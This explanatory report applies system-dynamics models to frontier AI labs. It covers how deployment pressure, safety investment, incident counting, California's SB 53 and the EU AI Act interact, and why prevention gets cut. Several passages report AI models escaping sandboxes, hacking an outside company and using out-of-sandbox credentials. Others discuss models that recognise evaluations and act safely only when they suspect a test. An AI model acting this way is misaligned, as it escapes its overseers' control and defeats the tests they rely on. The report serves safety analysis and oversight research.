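# Feedback loops between deployment pressure, safety investment and incident rates in AI labs

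## Stocks, flows and feedback in an AI lab

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many times a year, each must decide how soon to release a model and how much to spend on preventing the harm it might do. Those decisions affect how often things go wrong, and those incidents affect the next decisions. System dynamics is the study of feedback loops like this one, in which an effect influences its own cause. It examines how quantities build up and drain away, and what happens when feedback is delayed. Jay Forrester founded the field at MIT in the 1950s, borrowing from the control theory engineers use to design self-correcting machines. Researchers have since applied it to business, economics and, from the 1980s, accidents.

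### From training to release

Lab staff train a new model, test it, let some of their colleagues use it, and then release it to customers. They also test during training and keep monitoring after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides prevention into similar stages. During research, staff contain a model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. During internal use, they test its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) and watch its behaviour closely. After release, they guard against misuse and misalignment at scale. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes some of the tools. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, adjust the model after its main training, evaluate it before release, and then monitor users and restrict who gets access.

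A lab sets the rules for moving along this path in its safety framework, a published policy stating which model capabilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

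*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists features that these policies share, including conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy itself. In August 2026 OpenAI called its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A lab that rewrites its own rule may be catching up with the technology or lowering a standard it finds inconvenient, and the announcement alone is rarely enough to tell which. Outside law provides some fixed reference points, and OpenAI publishes a second document that links its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

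Commercial pressure and safety work meet most visibly just before release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in court that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site that follows OpenAI's restructuring. But the two are starting to meet earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This is because risks now emerge during development, according to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body.

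### Pressure, investment and incidents

Deployment pressure is the combined push from rivals, customers, investors and governments to release or use models sooner and more widely. It can't be measured directly, but there are signs of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, highlights the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was trying to loosen some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models after customers complained about refusals. Serving customers also uses computing capacity that could otherwise run safety tests. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises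 it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, also in September, because demand was straining its computing capacity.

Government pressure can be blunter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that President Trump announced in February that federal agencies were to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal counterweight to investor pressure. The company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of its directors. It remains to be seen how much this counterweight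 will affect decisions about release dates. An observer could try to gauge the pressure by tracking the time between releases, the days a lab allows for testing, and the requests for delay it turns down, though only the first is easy to see from outside.

Safety investment means the staff time, computing power, money and calendar time that a lab spends on finding and preventing harm from its models. Calendar time is the most visible part, because a pause has dates. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Head counts and budgets are less clear, because the same engineer may make a model more useful in the morning and harder to misuse in the afternoon, and the lab can choose how to classify that work.

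An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit that its developer set. A model that leaves its sandbox therefore counts even if it damages nothing outside. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. Some incidents become public through disclosures, press reports and lawsuits. Comparing labs of different sizes requires an incident rate, which is the number of incidents divided by a measure of exposure such as users, tasks or hours of operation. Both numbers are hard to obtain.

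### Weaknesses as a stock

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which it fills or drains. The stock to watch in a lab is its unresolved weaknesses: the flaws in models, safeguards and procedures that nobody has yet found or fixed. New models add to it as they ship, and so do new uses of old ones. Staff drain it by finding flaws and repairing them. The arithmetic is only this:

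stock at the end of a quarter = stock at the start + new weaknesses − weaknesses fixed

A hypothetical lab starts with 100 unresolved weaknesses, and its releases add 40 more each quarter. Its staff fix 20 in the first quarter, and in each later quarter they fix five more than in the previous one.

| Quarter | New weaknesses | Fixed | Stock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 135 |
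| 3 | 40 | 30 | 145 |
| 4 | 40 | 35 | 150 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 150 |
| 6 | 40 | 45 | 145 |

Over the first year the rate of fixing rises by 75%, yet the stock still grows by 50%. Growth stops only in quarter 5, when repairs catch up with arrivals, and by then the lab has 150 unfixed weaknesses. If releases also speed up, so that the inflow rises by five a quarter too, the gap between inflow and outflow stays at 20. After six quarters the stock reaches 220, although staff are fixing more than twice as many weaknesses per quarter as when they began. A lab in this position could truthfully announce that it was fixing more problems than ever, but it could not report the size of the stock, because no one can count undiscovered weaknesses.

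Real weaknesses also vary widely in seriousness, which a count ignores. Still, the AI Security Institute judged in October 2026 that capabilities had advanced faster than several risk management practices, which is roughly what outsiders would see if the inflow exceeded the outflow.

In the table, the inflow does not depend on the stock. In a real lab, the stock can affect its own flows, which creates a feedback loop. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction. Anthropic describes a possible reinforcing loop to its investors. It says its models write "a large and growing share of our code", in words that Nolan quotes, and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour in that work could plant vulnerabilities in the training of later models, so this year's weaknesses would add to next year's. If every ten unresolved weaknesses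 led to one more each quarter and nobody fixed any, the stock would double about every seven quarters. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, a paper that adapts system dynamics to accident analysis, explain that early growth in this pattern is slow enough to escape notice, and by the time people see it they may be too late to control it.

A balancing loop counteracts a change and moves a quantity towards a goal. Suppose the managers of the invented lab will tolerate 50 weaknesses and discover that they have 150. They assign staff in proportion to the excess, enough to deal with new weaknesses and remove a fifth of the excess each quarter. The excess falls from 100 to 80, then to 64, then to about 51, more slowly as the goal comes near. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a correction of this general kind. Limited internal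 use of a model exposed failures that existing tests had missed, and the company paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. The result of a balancing loop depends on its goal, so if the managers decide to tolerate 120 weaknesses, the same loop will settle at 120.

Delay is the time between a cause and its effect, and it can turn a sensible correction into a bad one. Suppose the managers see the figures in the table two quarters late. During quarter 6 the stock falls from 150 to 145, but the figure they see rises from 145 to 150. They may conclude that the extra repair work is failing and abandon it just as it begins to succeed, or they may double it needlessly. Marais and Leveson compare this to a helmsman in a narrow channel who turns the rudder, sees no response because the ship is heavy, turns it further, and ends up heading for the opposite bank.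 Sterman (2002), in *System Dynamics*, reports that people commonly ignore delays even when they know about them. Teachers of the subject use a board game that simulates a supply chain. Each player has only one supplier and one customer, yet average costs are ten times the optimum.

Sterman's larger subject is policy resistance, the tendency of a system to react to an intervention in ways that cancel some or all of its intended effect. Smokers who switched to low-tar cigarettes smoked more of them and held the smoke in longer. Levees led people to build on flood plains, which made floods more expensive. Anthropic's safeguards on Mythos and Fable may be a mild case, since they led to refusals, then complaints, and then an effort to loosen the safeguards. But the safeguards may just have been too strict, in which case loosening them was an ordinary correction.

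### Why accident researchers use feedback models

Safety margin is the distance between how people are running a system and the point at which serious accidents become likely. A growing stock of weaknesses can narrow this margin without causing any incident, which makes the narrowing hard to study by working backwards from accidents.

In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas that killed at least 2,000 people. The Indian government blamed badly performed maintenance. Marais and Leveson accept that an investigator could keep adding contributing factors, but argue that the list would still omit the most important fact, which is that over many years the plant had moved into a state where almost any change in routine could lead to a disaster. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues go further in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, arguing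 that if the event that triggered the loss had not happened, another would have triggered it.

Some accidents happen without any part failing. When NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander, the landing legs, the software and the engines had all worked as specified. The software registered the normal electrical noise of the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. People's decisions can combine in the same way. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987, the people who designed the ship, laid out the harbour, managed the cargo and set the timetable each made decisions that looked reasonable to them, but none could see how those decisions would interact.

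Researchers had other theories, including Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, which held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. A rival school studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, found very good safety records, and credited them to expertise, constant learning and the priority these organisations gave to safety. Leveson and colleagues think both schools overreached. They object to the rival school's conclusions because the organisations it studied understood their technology almost completely and changed it slowly. This objection applies directly to AI, since no frontier lab understands its technology that well or changes it that slowly.

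Neither theory supplied a mechanism for gradual change. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, offers one: organisations measure performance over the short term but observe safety only indirectly, over the long term. A manager who cuts a week of testing gains the week at once but learns of the harm to safety much later, if ever. Stocks and delays are well suited to describing this, but researchers were slow to use them. Shire, Jun and Robinson, in *The Application of System Dynamics Modelling to System Safety Improvement*, found a first application to safety in the early 1980s, then a long gap until 2002, and about three papers a year after that.

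Their example is a busy pharmacy, where schedule pressure makes the staff work faster, which shrinks the backlog and relieves the pressure. The pressure also makes them dispense the wrong medicines, which they then have to replace, so the backlog grows. Which feedback loop dominates depends on the size of each effect, which a diagram of arrows doesn't show.

Leveson and colleagues put numbers into their model of NASA's programme to return people to the Moon and go on to Mars. In their simulation, attempts to hurry development improved the schedule by less than 2 per cent, mainly because hurrying created rework, and seriously damaged the safety of the design. Early attention to safety improved both schedule and budget. These results are only as good as the model's assumptions about rework. A lab can also patch a released AI model far more easily than an engineer can alter a spacecraft after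 launch, so hurrying may do less harm in AI relative to the time it saves. But NASA managers had not expected the result, and they would have been unlikely to learn it from an account of past events.

Six loops of this kind connect deployment pressure, safety investment and incidents:

- Pressure to ship takes staff time away from prevention, and the neglected weaknesses return later as urgent work.
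- Long quiet periods make safeguards look excessive, and labs lower their standards.
- A serious incident raises safety effort for a while.
- People respond to a safety fix by using models more widely or more boldly, which offsets some of its benefit.
- Rival labs match one another's speed, and sometimes one another's caution.
- Courts, customers and governments react to incidents, and their reactions change what the next release will cost.

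## How incidents are counted and what the counts miss

All six loops involve incidents, but people can react only to the incidents they know about. Managers, rivals and regulators usually see a count, and counts rise and fall for reasons that may have little to do with safety.

### From event to statistic

Before an outsider can count an incident, someone has to notice it, report it to a manager or an authority, and publish it. The number of incidents that happen depends on how many unresolved weaknesses the lab has and how heavily people use its models. Detection depends on monitoring, since a lab that logs everything its agents do will find more incidents than one that reads a sample. Whether employees report what they find depends on the law and on how the lab treats people who bring bad news. Publication depends on company lawyers, journalists and database editors.

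published incidents = incidents that happen × share detected × share of those reported × share of those published

Suppose a lab has 200 incidents one year and 150 the next. Between the two years, it doubles the share of incidents it detects, and a new law leads it to disclose more of them.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Happened | 200 | 150 |
| Detected | 60 (30% of those that happened) | 90 (60%) |
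| Reported | 30 (50% of those detected) | 54 (60%) |
| Published | 6 (20% of those reported) | 18 (33%) |

The lab had a quarter fewer incidents, but its published count tripled. If the years had come in the opposite order, because the lab cut its monitoring and the law lapsed, incidents would have risen by a third while the published count fell by two-thirds. Outsiders see only the bottom row, and the lab's own managers can see only the second row and those below it.

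### What the public databases hold

The AI Incident Database, an open archive launched in 2020, logged 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly number had stayed under 100 until 2022. The report is an annual survey of the field and uses the database as its main source on incidents.

Incident totals depend on the rules for inclusion. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They count multiple articles about the same event as one incident, and they record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

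The editors' rule on near harm leaves out much of what a frontier lab would want to study. An event counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It qualifies if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. By the same reasoning, editors would normally leave out a model's attempt to leave its sandbox if the sandbox held, even though an accident investigator would be very interested in it.

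The number of new entries also depends on what the editors have been reading. The database gained 101 entries from August to October 2025, based on the numbering in Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*. Atherton's February 2026 roundup records 108 for the next three months. The numbering implies 109 for February to April 2026, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, gives 148 for May to July.

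The 36 per cent jump in one quarter partly reflects how the entries were collected. Of the 148 entries, 14 concern manipulated media in Kosovo's politics, because Atherton noticed reports about an election there and worked backwards through the local press. The batch also includes an event dated 2020. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Only 11 entries fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, while 27 are scams and 25 are political influence operations. Many of the scam entries name no model in their titles, so the total is a poor guide to any one lab's record.

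The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger and cruder count. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,011 incidents and hazards when the newest entry was dated 12 November 2026. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. Software collects AI-related events from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and two of OpenAI's language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The methodology gives the number of incidents and hazards as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The monitor listed about 17,048 in mid-September and grew by 1,963 in 57 days, or about 34 a day, which fits the higher figure.

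The monitor's automatic sorting produces some odd entries. It lists as hazards a German drone-software company's $30 million funding round and a disagreement between two men about whether AI will crash the price of Bitcoin. On 12 November it carried two entries on the same topic, smart glasses and cheating in South Korean exams. It also combines separate stories. A single September entry covers both the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment and a copyright lawsuit over news articles, and anyone studying lab safety would have to separate the two by hand.

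Stanford HAI charts the OECD's incidents but not its hazards, and finds a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. Longer-term comparisons need care because the OECD changed its sorting method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries.

Both databases rely on incidents that are already public, mostly through the news. A survey gets closer to what organisations themselves detect. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked businesses about AI incidents, and 8 per cent reported at least one in both 2024 and 2025. Among the businesses that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The survey can't show whether those businesses had more incidents or became better at spotting them. It also covers companies that use AI, most of which are not labs.

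### What labs must tell governments

Only a legal requirement can reliably reveal incidents that no journalist has heard about. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

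Summaries of the law differ on who must report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) mentions only large frontier developers, while a California Assembly analysis of the bill says any frontier developer must report. The statute's text, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, opens the reporting channel to "a frontier developer or a member of the public", which favours the Assembly's reading.

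The statute sets a high threshold for a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Assembly analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage; loss of control of a model, resulting in death or injury; and theft of or tampering with a model's weights, resulting in death or injury. The fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

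In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the event, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. State senator Scott Wiener called the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

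A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. None of these measures exposure, so even an official who had every report could not calculate an incident rate from them. Large developers also file summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. LawAI says they do so every quarter.

The public sees almost none of these filings, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes as confidential. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, state officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, and must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027. That deadline had not passed as of early December 2026.

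Labs also publish some documents themselves, but a watchdog called the Midas Project alleges that OpenAI released its Astra models without risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, September 2026). Even a complete set of assessments would not record actual incidents, because assessments describe what might go wrong. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that deal with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

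The European Union defines incidents more broadly. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

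The EU's code of practice for these models adds deadlines for a first report. Companies that sign it have two days after disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death, and fifteen after most other serious harm. A hack that injures nobody could therefore count under the EU rules but not under California's law. The Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, however, so it is less clear whether they cover a breakout by an unreleased research model. Neither the code nor the Act requires the AI Office to publish the reports it receives.

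### Incidents per what?

Even a perfect count would need dividing by something. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, as Tech.eu reported. In September 2026 OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave a figure of 1.2 billion. The two figures may not cover exactly the same products, but they suggest growth of about half. If incidents rose by 40 per cent over the same period, the rate per user would be

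1.40 ÷ 1.50 = 0.93

times what it was, a fall of about 7 per cent. A newspaper could report a surge in incidents while the company reported an improvement, and both would be right.

Weekly users are a crude measure of exposure. A person who asks for one recipe counts the same as an engineer who leaves forty agents running overnight. If each user also gave the models twice as many tasks as before, the 40 per cent rise in incidents would be a 53 per cent fall in incidents per task. For incidents in which agents break out of their limits, a better measure would be hours of unattended operation, which a lab can find out much more easily than an outsider can.

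The total number of incidents matters as well as the rate. A low rate doesn't help someone whose data an agent has deleted. Where a single incident could harm many people, the chance of one happening depends on the rate multiplied by the amount of use, so a lab that halves the rate but triples use increases the danger.

The OECD divides its incident count by the volume of AI news, and reports on its monitor's page that incidents have fallen as a share of that news. This corrects for growing press interest in AI but doesn't measure how much AI is used, so a wave of stories about share listings would lower the figure without making any model safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) appropriately presents its results as shifts in media coverage across 14 themes.

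Aviation has a much better denominator, passenger miles. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Driverless cars can also be measured by distance. Waymo, the robotaxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The analysis is the company's own, but outsiders can at least dispute it, because cars record their mileage, injury crashes are hard to hide, and human drivers provide a baseline. Chatbots have no agreed equivalent of miles driven or of an injury crash.

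A good injury-crash rate like Waymo's can also miss safety problems. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. If so, the episode adds nothing to the injury-crash rate. An earlier warning did appear in the AI Incident Database, whose list for May to July includes a report, dated April, of Waymo cars entering closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California.

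### When a low count earns a reward

Counting incidents also changes behaviour when people know they are judged by the result. Marais and Leveson describe a company that tries to make its workers more careful by rewarding those with the fewest reported incidents. Workers respond by not reporting small accidents and near misses. The reported number falls, so managers conclude that the workplace is safer and see less need to spend on safety. The problems that the missing reports would have exposed stay unfixed. Marais and Leveson cite a study of the California construction industry in which such a scheme made sites less safe.

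When the US Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity from prosecution for reporting near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. When it later withdrew the immunity, reports fell by a factor of six. If that fall started from the tripled level, pilots were then filing half as many reports as before the immunity began, so offering protection and then removing it may have been worse than never offering it. Marais and Leveson take these figures from another researcher, Tamuz, and give no dates or totals. Still, it is far more likely that pilots had been leaving most near-collisions unreported than that immunity tripled the number that occurred.

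A lab can create the same incentive without a bonus scheme. An engineer who reports a flaw in the week before a release may delay it, and colleagues will know who caused the delay. Companies face a similar choice, because the lab that publishes the most incidents gives the press the most to cover, while a more secretive rival appears to have fewer. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades what AI companies disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, and lists the effects of models after release among the main gaps. The fall fits this account, though companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy.

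SB 53 encourages disclosure by protecting employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, and by barring large developers from making materially false statements about such risks. Confidential filing may help somewhat as immunity did for pilots, since a lab has less to fear from a report its customers will never read, but outsiders learn less. Anonymised summaries are a compromise, but so few companies build frontier models that officials may have to choose between a summary too vague to be useful and one that lets readers guess the lab.

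### Few incidents and the safety margin

Even if a lab detects, reports and publishes everything, three years without a catastrophe is compatible with a large risk. If the chance of a catastrophe were 22 per cent in every quarter, the chance of twelve clean quarters in a row would be 0.78¹², or about 5 per cent. At the usual standard of statistical confidence, the record therefore rules out risks much above 22 per cent a quarter, but it does little to distinguish 10 per cent from 0.1 per cent. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, while a frontier lab keeps replacing its models with more capable ones.

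In its October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR examined the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. A safety margin that depends on limited capabilities shrinks as models become more capable, even if the incident count stays at zero.

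METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A lab with weak monitoring detects a smaller share of its incidents, so a short list of incidents is less reassuring than it seems.

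Labs try to fill the gap with tests, which can provoke bad behaviour before customers encounter it. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

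In Anthropic's own tests, inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's November 2026 report on the release. The improvement is less reassuring because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

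Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and breaks its limits half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 out of 100 runs, testers will see about two failures per hundred runs. In ordinary use, if it seldom suspected a test, the failure rate could approach fifty per hundred. The published figures don't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. A model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would, and better training may well explain most of the improvement. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare the test results with the model's behavior in ordinary use, where Anthropic relies on monitoring that METR found to be weaker than it had appeared.

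## How delivery pressure takes time from prevention

Comparing a model's test results with its behaviour in ordinary use takes skilled people weeks, and a manager with a release date usually wants them working on the release. Prevention is easy to put off because stopping it causes no immediate failures. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, system dynamics researchers at MIT, studied this problem inside companies for about a decade. They described a "capability trap", a reinforcing loop in which pressure for output cuts time for improvement, which lowers performance and raises the pressure. A later conference abstract, *The Capability Trap*, notes that most of the evidence comes from factories and chemical plants. This evidence doesn't establish whether AI labs fall into the same trap.

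### Why cutting prevention looks right

A team's output depends on how many hours it works and how much it produces per hour. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) call output per hour "capability", meaning the quality of a team's tools, skills and procedures, not the abilities of an AI model. Capability is a stock that grows slowly with time spent on improvement and shrinks as machines wear out and procedures go out of date. Working 20 per cent longer each week might raise output by 20 per cent, but only while the overtime lasts, whereas a better procedure raises the output of every later hour.

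A manager who is missing a target can push people to work harder or give them time to improve the process. Harder work raises output the same week, while improvement takes months to show results for a simple machine and can take several years for something as complex as product development. Some attempts at improvement fail altogether. So managers push for harder work first. Once staff can't work any longer hours, they make time by skipping maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises again at first, because capability declines slowly. When capability has declined enough, output falls short and managers push harder.

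Suppose a team has 100 hours a week, and spends 80 on production and 20 on improvement. Its capability starts at 1, and changes like this:

capability next quarter = 0.95 × capability now + 0.0025 × weekly hours of improvement

Twenty hours of improvement exactly offset the wear. Then a manager under pressure cuts improvement to five hours.

| Quarter | Hours producing | Hours improving | Capability | Weekly output |
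|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 80 |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 1.00 | 95 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 0.96 | 91 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 0.93 | 88 |
| 4 | 95 | 5 | 0.89 | 85 |
| 5 | 95 | 5 | 0.86 | 82 |
| 6 | 95 | 5 | 0.83 | 79 |

For five quarters, quarterly output is higher than before the cut. Total output since the cut doesn't fall below what the old schedule would have produced until quarter 11, and by then the manager may well have been promoted for the early gains.

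In quarter 6, output drops below its old level. The manager can cut the last five hours of improvement, which raises output to 83, but a quarter later it is back to 79 and there is no improvement time left to cut. Going back to 20 hours of improvement at that point would immediately reduce output to 63. The manager would have to accept that drop and explain it to senior management while waiting for capability to recover.

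### What happened inside companies

In 1991, the chemicals company Du Pont compared itself with its competitors and found that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance per dollar of plant than the industry's leaders, yet its plants' uptime was 10 to 15 per cent lower. Repenning and Sterman explain how a chemical plant gets into this state. Mechanics must repair a broken pump at once, so when managers cut the budget, mechanics do less planned maintenance. More pumps then break, and managers move more mechanics from planned maintenance to repairs.

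A Du Pont team built a model of this process and turned it into a role-playing game, which about 1,200 people had played by the end of 1992. Plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993 cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20 per cent, while costs rose by 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants that did not. Plants that adopt a new programme early may already have better managers, so the programme probably explains only part of the difference.

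BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose 30 per cent in the first six months, which managers tolerated because the game had led them to expect it. Pumps eventually went 58 months between failures, up from 12, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their earlier level, according to figures from the refinery's side. One team stopped the refinery from burning off butane, which took two weeks and $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how for eight years but had believed there was no time.

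*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) draws on 64 interviews to compare two programmes that the same executive led at an American carmaker's electronics division. The first cut the time to manufacture a product from about fifteen days to less than one and saved hundreds of millions of dollars. The second, meant to speed up product design, mostly failed. Engineers had to learn new software and document their designs for others to reuse while meeting their existing deadlines. One engineer recalled that they "crashed through the wall of innovation", a checkpoint the company had set after which no project was to use unproven technology.

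The factory programme's pilot plant more than halved its production time in the first year, but nobody could tell for years whether the new design process worked. Two programmes are too few to prove that this delay explains why their outcomes differed, but the result fits the theory. Much prevention work in an AI lab has a similar delay, since a better test built today may prove useful only when a later model fails it.

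People neglect prevention for reasons besides its slow results. In a factory, everyone can see a pile of defective parts, while the worn tool that made them is hidden inside a machine. Repairing a part also gives a more certain result than repairing the tool, and accountants can value a half-finished product but not a defect that never occurred. Yet the tool matters more, because it keeps producing defects until somebody fixes it. In an AI lab, blocking one harmful answer is like repairing a part, and finding out why training produced the answer is like repairing the tool.

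### Why managers blame their staff

Managers who push people harder also learn the wrong lesson. Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager who needs six more productive hours a week from each employee. Under pressure, employees find two of those hours by taking shorter breaks and browsing the web less, and the other four by quietly dropping training and maintenance. The manager sees only the six hours' worth of extra output, which seems to show that each employee had been wasting six hours a week, three times the true figure. When capability later declines and output falls, the manager concludes that people are slacking again.

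Staff make the mistake easier to make by hiding the work they have skipped. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them concealed known defects and hoped that a colleague's would be discovered first. Companies also promote the people who rescue late projects, so the next managers believe that rescuing projects is the way to succeed.

Executives at a frontier lab might halve the testing period, see the release go out on time, and notice nothing terrible that month. They could then conclude that the safety team had been padding its schedule, when the team had actually met the deadline by skipping work the executives didn't know it was doing.

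### Two software teams

In *Capability erosion dynamics*, Rahmandad and Repenning (2016) studied two software teams, a setting much closer to an AI lab. The teams' abilities diverged despite similar organisations and technology. *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, Rahmandad's earlier version of the research, gives the details under invented names. Both teams worked for the same large company. Alpha, with about 150 people, made customer relations software and at first led its market. Then its releases slipped, their quality fell, and sales became so weak that people doubted the product would survive. Beta, with more than 80 people, made part of a telecommunications switch and consistently released good work on time, except when it had to wait for the rest of the switch.

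The biggest visible difference between the teams was how much time they spent fixing earlier work. Alpha devoted 30 to 50 per cent of its development resources, the equivalent of 45 to 75 people, to urgent fixes for particular customers. Beta never spent more than 10 per cent.

Alpha's position can result from sensible management. Managers looking for the best workload might add a few features to the schedule, see whether the team releases more, and keep adding until extra pressure stops helping. Pressure does help at first. But hurried work contains more errors, which customers find months after the release and the same developers then have to fix. Flaws in the underlying code take even longer to surface. While managers are adjusting the workload, they see the extra releases but not the extra repairs, so they settle on a schedule that the team can't sustain. Rahmandad and Repenning call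 this the adaptation trap. It gets worse if the repairs take longer to arrive or if managers adjust the workload faster, because they can overshoot further before they see the extra repairs.

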